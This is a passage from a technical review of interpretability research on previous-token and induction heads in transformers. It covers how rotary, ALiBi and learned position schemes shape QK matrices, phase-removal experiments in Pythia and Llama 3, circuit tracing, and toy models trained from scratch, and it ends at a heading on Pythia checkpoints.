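Li ranked the heads in each of seven models by D. The table gives the median percentile of each model's five strongest previous-token heads, so 0.89 means that the median head has a higher D than 89% of the model's heads.

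| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile of D |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | RoPE, 25% of coordinates | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE, 25% of coordinates | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE, all coordinates | 0.79 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 0.21 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 0.14 |

All three rotary models rank above all four of the others. There are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, so if the position scheme made no difference, this would happen with probability 1/35, or 0.029, which is the lowest p-value possible with these seven models. The rotary models also all rank above the others when we use the top one, three or ten heads instead of five. But two of the three rotary models are from the Pythia family, and only one model uses ALiBi, so this is weaker evidence than seven unrelated models would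 provide.

The strongest previous-token heads in the rotary models are rotational only relative to other heads. Their D is about 0.61, the same as a random matrix's, while the median head's is 0.40 to 0.45. Training seems to have removed much of the rotation from most heads but not from these.

Li attributes the difference to how each scheme represents position. With learned absolute embeddings, a head can find the previous token by matching one position's vector with its neighbour's, much as it would match two words. A symmetric matrix can do this. It gives the next position the same score as the previous one, but the causal mask hides the next position. With ALiBi, the penalty on distance acts outside the QK matrix, so the matrix doesn't have to represent position. With RoPE, a previous-token head needs keys that are one step of rotation ahead of its queries, so W_Q and W_K must send the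 same input in directions that differ by an angle. If they do this for a whole plane of inputs, their product contains a rotation by that angle.

This explanation can't be quite complete, because the hand-built previous-token head reads only the constant coordinate. Its QK matrix is a number times c c^T, where c is the constant direction, so it is symmetric and has a D of 0. So with RoPE, a previous-token head doesn't need complex eigenvalues. Since Cheng and colleagues found that trained heads also have nearly constant queries and keys, the high D may come partly from weights that ordinary inputs hardly use. Learned absolute embeddings don't require a symmetric matrix. In Li's small models trained from scratch, the fastest-forming solution was antisymmetric.

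D is not a reliable way to find previous-token heads outside rotary models. Across all 144 heads in GPT-2, D correlates weakly with the previous-token score (0.29), even though the strongest previous-token heads have a low D. In the three rotary models, the correlations are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.38.

Li also tried to link D to particular rotary frequencies. Statistics about the rotary pairs accounted for some of D's association with previous-token attention, but in the Pythia models they still accounted for about a third of it after Li shuffled how the coordinates were paired. The true pairing accounted for more of the association than the shuffled ones, but the difference was barely significant in Pythia-410m (p = 0.039) and not significant in Pythia-1.4B.

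### Removing the rotary phase

Changing a head and measuring induction gives stronger evidence than eigenvalues. A rotary pair's contribution to the score at distance r can be split in two:

L cos(f r − φ) = L cos φ cos(f r) + L sin φ sin(f r)

L is the product of the query and key lengths in the pair, and f and φ are the pair's frequency and angle, as before. The cosine term would be the same for a token r places earlier or later, so only the sine term distinguishes the two directions. Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time, leaving the cosine terms and any unrotated coordinates in place.

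In the hand-built head with three fast pairs, this moves the peak to the current token. The current token's sum stays at 1.92, while the previous token's falls from 3.00 to 1.25. With A = 6.4, the previous token would get about 1% as much attention as the current one, and the head would write the wrong record.

Li did this to every head in the three rotary models and measured the loss on repeated random tokens. The table shows the head with the largest effect in each model. The last column converts the losses into the typical probability of the correct token.

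| Model | Head | Rank as a previous-token head | Loss before and after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52, 2.24 | 59%, 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56, 1.11 | 57%, 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30, 0.91 | 74%, 40% |

If the most important head in each model were picked at random, the chance that all three would rank so high would be about 1 in 75 million. Between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01.

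The losses show that much of the induction remained, although the preprint's abstract describes it as eliminated. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of nearly 11. Even in Pythia-410m, the correct token kept a typical probability of 11%, so other heads must have supplied some of the missing information, or head 5.2 must still have attended to the previous token part of the time.

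Llama's head 14.26 is also among the three strongest previous-token heads in Cheng and colleagues' study of the Instruct version. When they stopped six fast pairs from rotating, the head lost most of its attention to the previous token. Together, the two experiments connect fast rotation, previous-token attention and induction in this head.

Llama's strongest previous-token head is in layer 0, and removing its phase had little effect. Li suggests that the head comes too early to feed induction. This is doubtful, because what a head writes in layer 0 stays in the residual stream, and the critical head in Pythia-1.4B is in layer 1. Redundancy is a better explanation. Li also mentions it, because changing other strong previous-token heads one at a time had almost no effect.

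GPT-2 has no rotary phase to remove, so Li removed the antisymmetric part of its QK matrices instead. Doing this to the previous-token head 4.11 raised the induction loss by about 50%. Doing it to the induction head 5.1 raised the loss much more, from 0.21 to 1.77.

In Pythia-410m, head 5.2 has the output that best fits the induction heads' keys and the phase that matters most for induction. That's good evidence for K-composition, though Li didn't test the path between the heads directly. Head 5.2 could also affect the induction heads through their queries or values, or through heads in between. For Llama 3, Li's evidence covers the previous-token head but not what reads its output.

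### Tracing attention on individual prompts

Tracing methods show which heads communicate on a given prompt, whereas weights show only which heads could. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella look for the parts of the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a particular token. They used an earlier version of the method to trace a circuit in GPT-2 in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024). In rotary models, the 2025 method needs a separate QK matrix for each distance between tokens.

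Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, remove this complication by applying the rotation to the residual vectors. For the key at position j, they replace x_j with

x̃_j = W_K⁺ R_j W_K x_j

where R_j is the rotation for position j and W_K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_K. Since W_K W_K⁺ is the identity, W_K x̃_j equals R_j W_K x_j, the correctly rotated key. A similar change to the query allows one fixed QK matrix to give the exact score at every distance. The rotation still affects composition, because an earlier head's output passes through it before it reaches the fixed matrix.

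To explain why a head attends from one token to another, Franco and colleagues split the two tokens' residual vectors into the outputs of earlier components. They split each output further along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix, then remove the pieces with the greatest estimated effect until the attention weight falls below a threshold. If a removed piece came from an earlier head and entered through the keys, the two heads K-compose on that prompt.

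They traced the name-identification task in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, among other models. The average circuit had 76 components and 147 links in Pythia, and 87 components and 215 links in Gemma. Heads in these rotary models therefore influence where later heads attend, and most links used a single singular direction of the receiving head. But the task isn't induction on repeated tokens, and the method doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer's output. Pythia's circuits also varied with the wording of the prompt, which a ranking based on weights alone can't show.

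Induction heads in rotary models also feed other circuits. *Talking Heads* (2024), by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, reports V-composition between an induction head in Pythia-160m, 4.11, and head 6.6. Head 6.6 in turn communicates with head 9.5, which copies the chosen name into the prediction. (GPT-2's 4.11, by coincidence, is its previous-token head.)

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found both steps of the circuit in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They derived their method for attention without rotation and left out position, so their results are evidence about K-composition in general more than about RoPE. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Some heads move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates a feature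 meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" has features that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed these features from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

In this example, the scores of the heads that write the record depend mainly on a match between a first name in the query and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Like Gemma's apostrophe head, these heads seem to handle one kind of word pair, which suggests that large models divide at least some previous-token work among specialised heads.

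## Position information in the residual stream of rotary models

In the first layer of a rotary model, a previous-token head copies the identity of the previous token but not its position in the text. Trained rotary models build up position information in the residual stream, however, so a previous-token head in a later layer may copy some of it. The heads whose rotations mattered most for induction, 5.2 in Pythia-410m and 14.26 in Llama 3, are both in late enough layers for this to be possible.

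### What the head writes under each scheme

Absolute position is a token's index in the text, such as "this is token 57". Relative order is a token's place relative to other tokens, such as "the token before this one was Ada", and is all that K-composition needs. A pointer is the absolute position of another token, copied to the current token, such as "Ada last occurred at position 1".

A previous-token head in GPT-2 copies the previous token's position along with its identity. That position is a pointer, but it always points one token back, so a later head can't use it to find the earlier "Ada". Only a duplicate-token head can write a pointer that is useful for induction.

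| Scheme | Does a previous-token head write the previous token's identity? | Does it also write absolute position? | Could a duplicate-token head write a pointer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute embeddings | Yes | Yes, unless its OV circuit discards it | Yes |
| RoPE, first layer | Yes | No, apart from a faint trace | No |
| RoPE, later layers | Yes | Only if earlier layers have produced it | Only if earlier layers have produced position information |
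| NoPE | Yes, from the second layer on | Only if earlier layers have produced it | Only if earlier layers have produced position information |

The faint trace of position comes from the softmax. A rotary score depends only on distance, but later tokens have more tokens to attend to, so a head that isn't perfectly sharp gives the previous token less attention later in the text. The hand-built head with three fast pairs and A = 6.4 gives the previous token 99% of its attention in a 20-token text but only about 80% in a 60-token text. A later layer could in principle read position from how weak the head's record of the previous token has become.

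Keeping position out of the values doesn't seem to make the head perform worse. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 128 tokens were tested on sequences of 256. A score for attention to the previous token fell from 0.55 to 0.20 with absolute position vectors, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 with a relative scheme. The relative scheme differs from RoPE in that it adds a vector for each distance to the keys, but it also keeps position out of the values. Its query comes from the token's embedding, and the head fails on tokens that weren't in the training data. A rotary head with nearly constant queries should mostly avoid this problem.

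### How the causal mask reveals position

A rotary model automatically distinguishes only the start of the text from other positions. The first position can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on the first token. If every text begins with the same start marker, each layer's vector at that position is the same in every text, and the model can use it as a fixed reference point.

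Suppose the marker is at position 0 and a head spreads its attention evenly. The marker then gets a weight of 1/(i+1) at position i, which is 1/2 at position 1, 1/10 at position 9 and 1/11 at position 10. If the head's OV circuit copies something distinctive from the marker, the strength of that signal gives the absolute position. The signal is precise near the start but quickly becomes less so, since neighbouring weights differ by about 1/i².

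RoPE can also add position information to the residual stream. A token's distance to the first token is its absolute position, so any head that recognises the first token and has a rotating pair of dimensions can produce an output that varies with position. For example, pair 119 in Gemma's apostrophe head contributes a different amount to the first token's score at different positions.

Position information can arise without a start marker. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, point out that without a marker, a head that attends evenly has the same average output at every position, but a head that gives some tokens more weight than others does not. The first token can attend only to itself. The second can give more weight to the higher-scoring of two tokens, the third to the highest-scoring of three, and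 so on. In the simplest version, each token has a random number from a standard normal distribution that serves as both its score and its value. The average output is then 0 at the first position and 0.36 at the second, and by the hundredth it is within 3% of its limit of 1. Dong and colleagues simulated a version with one slow rotary pair on 10,000 sequences and found the same shape, a fast rise followed by a plateau.

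Position also affects the length of the vectors, an effect that averaging over texts would hide. The mean of n unrelated vectors gets shorter as n grows, roughly as 1/√n. The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* tentatively uses this to explain an odd result in a two-layer attention-only model. When "A" had occurred twice, followed by B the first time and C the second, the induction head attended more to C if C was close to the end. On random tokens, the head still attended more to recent positions in general after all position embeddings and seven of the eight first-layer heads were removed. The model wasn't rotary, but the explanation doesn't depend on the position scheme. If the explanation is right, an induction head in a rotary model may attend more to recent matches for a reason unrelated to its slow pairs.

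Over several layers, the mask also makes early tokens more influential. If attention is even in two layers and we ignore the residual connection, the first of 100 tokens accounts for 5.2% of the output at the last position, while the hundredth accounts for 0.01%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses this effect together with RoPE in a simplified case where each head has a single slow pair. The rotation makes attention within one layer fall off slightly with distance, and the growing influence of early tokens across layers counteracts this decay.

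### Positional vectors in trained models

Dong and colleagues measured how much position information trained models contain. They ran 32,000 texts of equal length through each model and averaged the residual vectors at each position t and layer l:

h_(l,t) = u_l + m_(l,t) + c_(l,t)

Here u_l is the average over all texts and positions, m_(l,t) is the average at position t minus u_l, and c_(l,t) is the remainder, which varies from text to text. In a model without absolute position information, m would be zero everywhere.

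Their main rotary model was TinyLlama-1.1B, which they trained for a further 50 billion tokens with a context of 2,048. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct average vectors. By layer 7, the averages were spread out evenly over all positions. The first-layer result also held in Llama 3 8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B.

In variants of TinyLlama that could attend only to the last 512 tokens in each layer, the beginning of the text was the only source of absolute position information. After one layer, again only the first few positions had distinct average vectors. Each further layer added about 512 distinct positions, which matches how far information from the start of the text can travel per layer. Tokens beyond that reach all had the same average vector.

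Dong and colleagues removed parts of the first four tokens' value vectors to test whether later positions depend on those tokens. The table gives the perplexity and, in brackets, the cosine similarity between the average vectors at later positions before and after the removal. For comparison, the last column gives the results of removing the values of a much larger group of tokens, up to position 256.

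| Model | Unchanged | First four: whole value removed | First four: only m removed | Later group: whole value removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, RoPE | 6.06 | 11.98 (0.84) | over 1,000 (0.17) | 6.44 (0.99) |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.74 | 16.27 (0.75) | over 1,000 (0.21) | 6.63 (1.00) |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 8.03 (0.98) | over 1,000 (0.54) | 6.56 (1.00) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 (0.98) | 217 (0.74) | 8.03 (1.00) |

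Dong and colleagues conclude that the positional part of the first tokens anchors the positional vectors of all the others. The first tokens clearly matter more than the next few hundred. But the column with the largest effect is hard to interpret, because removing only m does far more damage than removing the whole value, which includes m.

The likely reason is that the first tokens receive much of the attention, about 47% on average in Llama 3, but have very short value vectors, so attending to them has almost no effect. Their m must then nearly cancel u. Removing m leaves u uncancelled, and attention adds a large amount of it to every later token. We would expect this to raise perplexity above 1,000 whether or not the model uses absolute position.

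The column where the whole value is removed gives a fairer test, and the effects there are moderate. The similarities in that column are still weak evidence, because the vectors include u, which is the same at all positions and could keep the similarity high even after the position-specific part is gone. In Llama 3, the damage isn't specific to position, since removing the text-specific part c from the first tokens raised the perplexity to 17.6, about as much as removing u and m together (17.2).

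An average over 32,000 texts can also reveal a signal much too weak for a head to use on one text, so distinct averages don't show that a head could distinguish token 1,000 from token 1,001. But Dong and colleagues found that TinyLlama makes some use of the signal. When they removed the positional part from the queries and keys, attention to the first tokens dropped sharply and the scores no longer faded with distance as before. Some of the fading that people attribute to RoPE may therefore come from the residual stream.

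*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) proposes a way to separate the direct effect of the mask on attention from position information in the stream. It uses a statistic, ΔR², that is positive when a head has access to absolute position beyond what the rotary scores provide, and compares its value with and without the causal mask:

mask share = 1 − ΔR²(without mask) / ΔR²(with mask)

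Without the mask, the softmax has the same number of terms for every query, so whatever remains should come from the residual stream. The method assumes that the contributions of the mask and the stream add up. As an indirect check, the paper disables RoPE in two ways, by leaving out the rotation and by scrambling it, and gets nearly the same ratios in every model. But earlier layers use the mask to produce position information, so removing it also changes what they write to the stream. The calculation may therefore attribute part of the stream's contribution to the mask.

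### GPT-2 with blurred position vectors

GPT-2 has a position vector for every token, but its main previous-token head hardly depends on the vectors' precise values. An informal experiment on GPT-2 small averaged the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens shared the same vector. The attention pattern of head 4.11 was almost unchanged, and the head still attended to the previous token. When a prompt called for repeating a word, the model still gave the right word a probability of over 99%. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 or 100.

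The order within a group has to come from the causal mask. Some early heads attend broadly to all earlier tokens, so their output changes gradually along the text. Heads such as 2.2 and 3.3 read this output and give higher scores to later tokens, but the mask removes every token after the current one. These heads also give a low score to any token that matches the current one, which rules out the current token itself and leaves the previous token with the highest remaining score. Head 4.11 appears to combine the results of six such heads into a much cleaner pattern.

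Two further tests fit this account:

- Preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupted head 4.11, although the position vectors were intact.
- Blurring the position information in the stream just before head 2.2 did severe damage to that head, while blurring it just before 4.11 did little to 4.11.

The method also fails when the same token occurs twice in a row. The early heads then suppress the previous token along with the current one, and 4.11's attention pattern is visibly flawed there. The evidence is mainly attention plots for a few prompts, so the details are less certain than the basic result.

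Hengyu Li's explanation for the nearly symmetric QK matrices of GPT-2's previous-token heads was that these heads can match one position's vector with its neighbour's. Head 4.11 complicates this explanation because it seems to work less directly. Rotary models have little need to relay position information this way. When Cheng and colleagues stopped six fast-rotating pairs of dimensions in Llama and Qwen, information in the residual stream evidently didn't make up for the loss.

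### Induction without any position encoding

Without any position encoding (NoPE), a previous-token head has to rely on position information relayed from an earlier layer. Barbero and colleagues prove that a single NoPE head can't reliably attend to the previous token, but their proof depends on two copies of a token having the same vector, as they do at the input. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* gives a three-layer construction with the previous-token head in the second layer, after the causal mask has made the copies differ. For example, a first-layer head that attends evenly to all tokens so far gives the start marker less weight at the later copy.

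In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the weights 1/(i+1) for neighbouring positions start to round to the same number at around position 200. A real NoPE model would therefore need several heads with different attention patterns, or something like GPT-2's method, which only has to order nearby tokens.

NoPE models also depend much more on the start of the text. When Dong and colleagues removed the values of the first four tokens from a NoPE version of TinyLlama, its perplexity rose from 7.56 to over 1,000, compared with 11.98 for the rotary version. This NoPE model began as a rotary one and may have adapted badly, but the perplexity of another that they trained from scratch also rose, from 11 to 225.

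### Pointers in rotary models

Rotary models can acquire absolute position, so they could perform induction by Q-composition. None of the studies of Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen described so far tests for this, so it is still an open question whether any rotary model does it. The tracing method of Franco and colleagues could detect a pointer entering through the queries, but they applied it to name identification, not to repeated tokens.

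An induction head's behaviour alone can't show whether it uses Q-composition or K-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) shows that a well-known model of human memory has nearly the same structure as a Q-composition head. After recalling one word from a list, people tend to recall its neighbours next, and more often the words that followed it than the words before. GPT-2's induction head 5.1 has the same two biases in its attention scores. But K-composition would produce them too if the previous-token head also attended weakly to tokens slightly further back. Such a head leaves a strong record of "Ada" one position later and weaker ones at the next few positions, but the causal mask prevents it from leaving any at earlier positions.

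A pointer in a rotary model would have to be accurate to a single token, and the measurements of positional vectors don't establish that the residual stream contains position information that precise. A relative pointer, such as "Ada last occurred 4 tokens back", would be easier to use. A later head could rotate its query by one step less than that distance and use its fast pairs to attend to the token after the earlier "Ada". But the duplicate-token head can't write the distance, because its values aren't rotated and its output is the same however far back the earlier "Ada" is. The model would have to compute the distance from two absolute positions, presumably in a feed-forward layer.

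Hengyu Li's phase-removal experiment puts an upper bound on how much a pointer could contribute to induction in Pythia-410m. Most of the model's induction goes through head 5.2, and other previous-token heads could account for the rest. A direct test would be to find the duplicate-token heads in a rotary model, subtract the positional part m from the values they copy, and check whether the induction heads still attend to the right position.

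## Two-layer models trained from scratch

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, a single-author preprint by Hengyu Li, tests whether training could reach a solution other than the one it normally finds, which inspecting a finished model cannot show. Li trained small models while penalising the usual solutions.

The models have two attention-only layers, with four heads per layer and 32 coordinates per head. For each training sequence, Li draws a random rule that gives every token a successor. The next token follows the rule 90% of the time and is random otherwise. Memorising successors does not help because the rule changes with every sequence, so the model has to look up what followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

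Some models had learned absolute position embeddings and others had RoPE. One penalty pushed each head's QK matrix, W_Q^T W_K, towards symmetry. A second penalty, used only in the RoPE models, suppressed the rotary phase (the sine terms that Li removed from trained heads in Pythia and Llama). Each setting had five runs with different random seeds.

| Position scheme | Penalty | Steps until induction formed | Relative to no penalty |
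|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | None | 600 in all five runs | 1 |
| Learned absolute | Towards a symmetric QK matrix | 1,740 ± 241 | 2.9 |
| RoPE | None | 940 ± 55 | 1 |
| RoPE | Towards a symmetric QK matrix | about 1,560 | 1.66 |
| RoPE | Rotary phase suppressed | about 1,300 | 1.4 |

Both penalties removed almost all of what they targeted, but the models in every setting still reached the best loss the task allows, with strong previous-token and induction heads. Five runs per setting are enough to establish the delays, because with either position scheme, every run with the symmetry penalty was slower than every run without it, and phase suppression slowed training almost as consistently.

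The rotary phase is therefore useful but not necessary. Removing it from one head in the trained Pythia-410m severely damaged induction because the rest of the model had come to depend on that head. A model trained without the phase from the start learns induction another way, after a modest delay.

The large delay for learned absolute embeddings contradicted Li's preregistered prediction. It also means that results from these small models don't predict which solution large models will end up with. The small models learn the antisymmetric solution fastest, whereas the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 and similar models, which train on far more data, are closer to symmetric. Li reports in a companion note that encouraging the symmetric solution, instead of penalising the antisymmetric one, slows training by a factor of only 1.3.

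### How a symmetric rotary head tells before from after

With learned absolute embeddings, a head with a symmetric QK matrix, M = W_Q^T W_K, gives two positions the same positional score whichever one is the query. A head that scores the previous position highly therefore tends to score the next one highly too, but the causal mask hides it. The head must still score the previous position above the current one, which is awkward because a symmetric matrix that matches similar vectors usually matches a vector best with itself.

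An antisymmetric matrix avoids the problem because it gives every vector a score of exactly zero with itself, and if it gives the previous position a positive score, it gives the next one an equally large negative score. This probably explains why models with learned absolute embeddings find the antisymmetric solution so much faster.

With RoPE, M is the QK matrix only at distance zero. At other distances, each rotary pair's score also includes the sine term, L sin φ sin(f r). This term is zero at r = 0, so it doesn't appear in M, and making M symmetric doesn't remove it. For example, a fast pair with f = φ = 1 scores L for the token one step before and −0.42L for the token one step after. The hand-built previous-token head also scores the previous token above the next one, and its QK matrix is symmetric. In Li's runs, the previous-token heads with symmetric matrices kept their full rotary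 phase, and their scores varied with distance as in the unconstrained models.

With the phase suppressed, the score is the same at equal distances before and after the current token, yet in these runs it peaked at the previous token. A sum of cosines can peak there if a fast-rotating pair has a negative weight. Suppose one pair turns by 1 radian per token with weight −0.4, and another by 0.56 radians with weight 1. Their sum is 0.60 at the current token, 0.63 at the previous one and 0.60 at the one before that. Other pairs would have to prevent similarly high scores further back.

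The score at distance 1 exceeds those at neighbouring distances by only 0.03, compared with 0.34 if both pairs could use their phase to peak at distance 1. A head without the phase therefore needs queries and keys with much larger norms, which may explain some of the delay.

### The order in which the parts form

Li reports only when these small models completed the circuit. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked how the circuit's parts developed in a two-layer attention-only model with learned position embeddings. The model has about 3 million parameters and was trained on ordinary text.

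They divided training into stages using an estimate of how freely the weights can change without raising the loss, and placed the boundaries where this estimate levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's heads and predictions during each stage.

| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one. Removing the position vectors makes almost no difference. |
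| 900 to 6,500 | The position vectors become useful, and the model learns common sequences of three and four tokens. K-composition begins. |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend increasingly to the previous token. |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves. |

K-composition scores (the measure Li used in Pythia) between the future previous-token heads and the future induction heads rose before the induction circuit's attention patterns formed. The induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads later fell. The weights were therefore partly aligned before either kind of head performed its eventual function, and the connection then became more selective.

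This early alignment may first have served another purpose. Some first-layer heads already attended slightly more to the previous token while the model was learning common sequences, and a second-layer head could use their output to recognise the last two tokens. Hoogland and colleagues describe the early composition as laying the foundations of the circuit, but they didn't test what it did at the time.

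The same stages appeared in the estimate for all five random seeds, though the measurements of individual heads come from one run. No equivalent record of K-composition exists for a small rotary model. In Pythia, K-composition appears in the same short period as induction.

### A proof that training can build the circuit

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* proves that gradient descent can produce both heads in a simplified rotary model. Each prompt lists inputs and their labels, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, ..., and ends with an input whose label the model has to predict. The labels are a linear function of the inputs, and the function changes with every prompt. The inputs come from a small set of perpendicular vectors, and the prompt is long enough that the last input has almost certainly appeared earlier. The model only has to find an earlier copy and repeat the label that followed it,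 so the task is a form of induction.

Cheng and colleagues make three main assumptions. The token embeddings lie on a cone, which in this model means that they all contain the same vector c, with each token's content in separate coordinates. The pairs that carry content rotate very slowly, by at most about 1/N² radians per token in a prompt of N tokens. The cosines of the pairs that carry c must add up to nearly a single peak:

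|Σ_k cos(f_k r) − C_1 δ(r) − C_2| ≤ L C_1/N, for every distance r up to N in either direction

Here δ(r) is 1 at r = 0 and 0 elsewhere, C_1 is the height of the peak above a constant background C_2, and L is another constant (no longer a length).

At the start of training, the first head's queries are zero, so it attends evenly to everything, while the second head attends slightly more to records that match the last input. In the first stage, gradient descent changes only the first head's query matrix. The loss falls when each label's position holds a clearer record of the input just before it, so training rotates the queries back by one position. In the second stage, the first head stays fixed and the second head learns to attend more sharply to the matching records.

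According to the theorem, the first head ends up giving the previous token all but about 1/√N of its attention, ignoring constants. With high probability, the second head attends almost entirely to labels that followed copies of the last input. If each label came five tokens after its input instead of one, then by the same argument the first head would attend five tokens back. The data therefore determine how far back the head attends, and RoPE makes that distance easy to represent.

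### How far the theorem is from a real model

Most of the circuit is in place before training, and only parts of the two query matrices can change. The first head's fixed key matrix turns c into the same key that Wendler's recipe uses, and the head can't read content. The model stores each layer's output next to its input instead of adding them, which keeps the record in its own coordinates. The second head's fixed key matrix reads from those coordinates, so the model doesn't have to learn K-composition. Li's models, by contrast, trained from scratch with several heads per layer.

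The algorithm also makes the first layer learn before the second. Cheng and colleagues justify this with earlier evidence that layers converge at different times. In Hoogland's run, too, previous-token attention increased before induction, but K-composition was already growing by then.

The single-peak assumption is harder to justify. Cheng and colleagues plotted the summed cosines of the most active pairs in Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and found the expected pattern. The formula also requires the background around the dominant peak to be nearly flat. In the hand-built head with all 64 pairs, the background isn't flat enough, because the sum keeps falling well past the peak's neighbours.

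No small set of frequencies can satisfy the formula over a long prompt. A sum of m cosines and a constant satisfies a linear recurrence, so each value depends on the values around it. An isolated peak over a nearly flat background breaks the recurrence unless N is at most L(2m + 2). The theorem also assumes that N is much larger than the number of dimensions, and therefore than 2m. Both conditions can hold only if L is large, and a large L loosens the tolerance.

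A real head doesn't need a flat background, since softmax only requires the peak to be well above every other score. The theorem's conclusion may therefore hold under weaker assumptions, but the proof doesn't establish that. Cheng and colleagues say training may be much less predictable in deep models, though they still expect fixed-distance heads to emerge.

### Heads for position and heads for content

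Cheng and colleagues designed their model to use the first head only for position and the second only for content. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, examined whether heads specialise in this way when the design doesn't require it. They trained a rotary model with 12 layers and one head per layer on two tasks, using sequences of 17 tokens.

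In the number task, each number gives how many tokens to step back. Given "k m 2 1", the model starts at the end, moves back one token to "2", then two tokens to "k", which is the answer. In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters whose second letter points to an earlier pair beginning with that letter. Given "G5 DG BD", the model goes from "BD" to "DG" to "G5". Both tasks take one to four steps.

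The letter task resembles the second half of the induction circuit. It needs no previous-token head, because each pair already has the letter to match and the information to copy in the same place.

The researchers classified each head by swapping tokens and checking whether its attention stayed at the same positions (positional) or moved with the tokens (symbolic). By the time accuracy peaked, the heads had become clearly one or the other. In the number task, positional heads stepped back and symbolic heads carried the answer up through the remaining layers, while the letter task involved only symbolic heads. The researchers didn't remove any heads, so the evidence that specialisation is necessary is its correlation with accuracy over the course of training.

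They also prove that a head with one rotary pair can perform a step of either task. For the number task, every token has the same key, and the query for the number m is that key turned back by m steps. The previous-token head is the special case in which every query is the key turned back by one step. The trained model's queries and keys were arranged similarly in the rotary pair that contributed most.

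In this construction, if the vectors have length 1, the best score exceeds the next best by at most 2π²/n² in a text of n tokens. This is because, with enough distances, two of them must give nearly the same angle, which also causes the false matches in the hand-built head. The letter construction avoids this problem if its pair rotates slowly enough or not at all.

The researchers then added irrelevant tokens at the start of the text. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, but the number model failed with almost any extra length. The bound can't fully explain the failure, because the trained head has 64 pairs, and several pairs together can rule out false matches over thousands of tokens. A more likely cause is that training on 17-token sequences didn't require the model to rule out matches further back.

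Urrutia and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without reasoning. On one-step versions with 100 tokens, accuracy was below 10% for numbers and above 65% for letters. This is weak evidence about rotary heads, because the models' developers don't publish their position schemes and counting back dozens of tokens is much harder than finding the previous one.

### Heads that need both

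Some heads need both position and content, like the one in Gemma that attends to an apostrophe only when it is the previous token. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) proves that a head can be both purely positional and purely symbolic on the same text only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score. This is because a purely positional score can't depend on the token, and a purely symbolic score can't depend on its position. A head that scores highly on both measures may therefore be spreading its attention evenly.

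They tested real mixing of content and position with a "partial induction" task. The text consists of letter-number pairs, and the last token is a letter that has appeared at least twice. The model has to return the number paired with that letter's most recent appearance. A head needs content to find the letter's appearances and position to choose the most recent one. The researchers prove that neither a head that uses only content nor one that uses only position can solve the task in a simple one-layer model.

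A single head can solve the task with two rotary frequencies, one of them zero. The unrotated pair of dimensions matches the letter, and the other pair favours the nearer match. In experiments, one-layer models with a single frequency failed, while models with both succeeded as long as the second frequency wasn't too high. If the second pair can rotate more than half a turn within the text, a nearer match doesn't always score higher.

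To reliably attend to the most recent match, an induction head has to mix position and content in the same way. The hand-built induction head does so only weakly, because its slowest-rotating pair scores recent tokens only slightly higher. Adding a somewhat faster pair would strengthen this bias.

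## Pythia across its training checkpoints

Olsson and colleagues found that in language models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads form suddenly during a short period early in training. The loss curve shows a visible bump in this period, and the models gain most of their in-context learning, measured as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th.

The small models in that study weren't rotary, which left open whether rotary models develop the same way. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, make it possible to check. All of them trained on the same dataset with 2.1 million tokens per step. Each has 154 public checkpoints: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000 (300 billion tokens).

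### Induction at about two billion tokens

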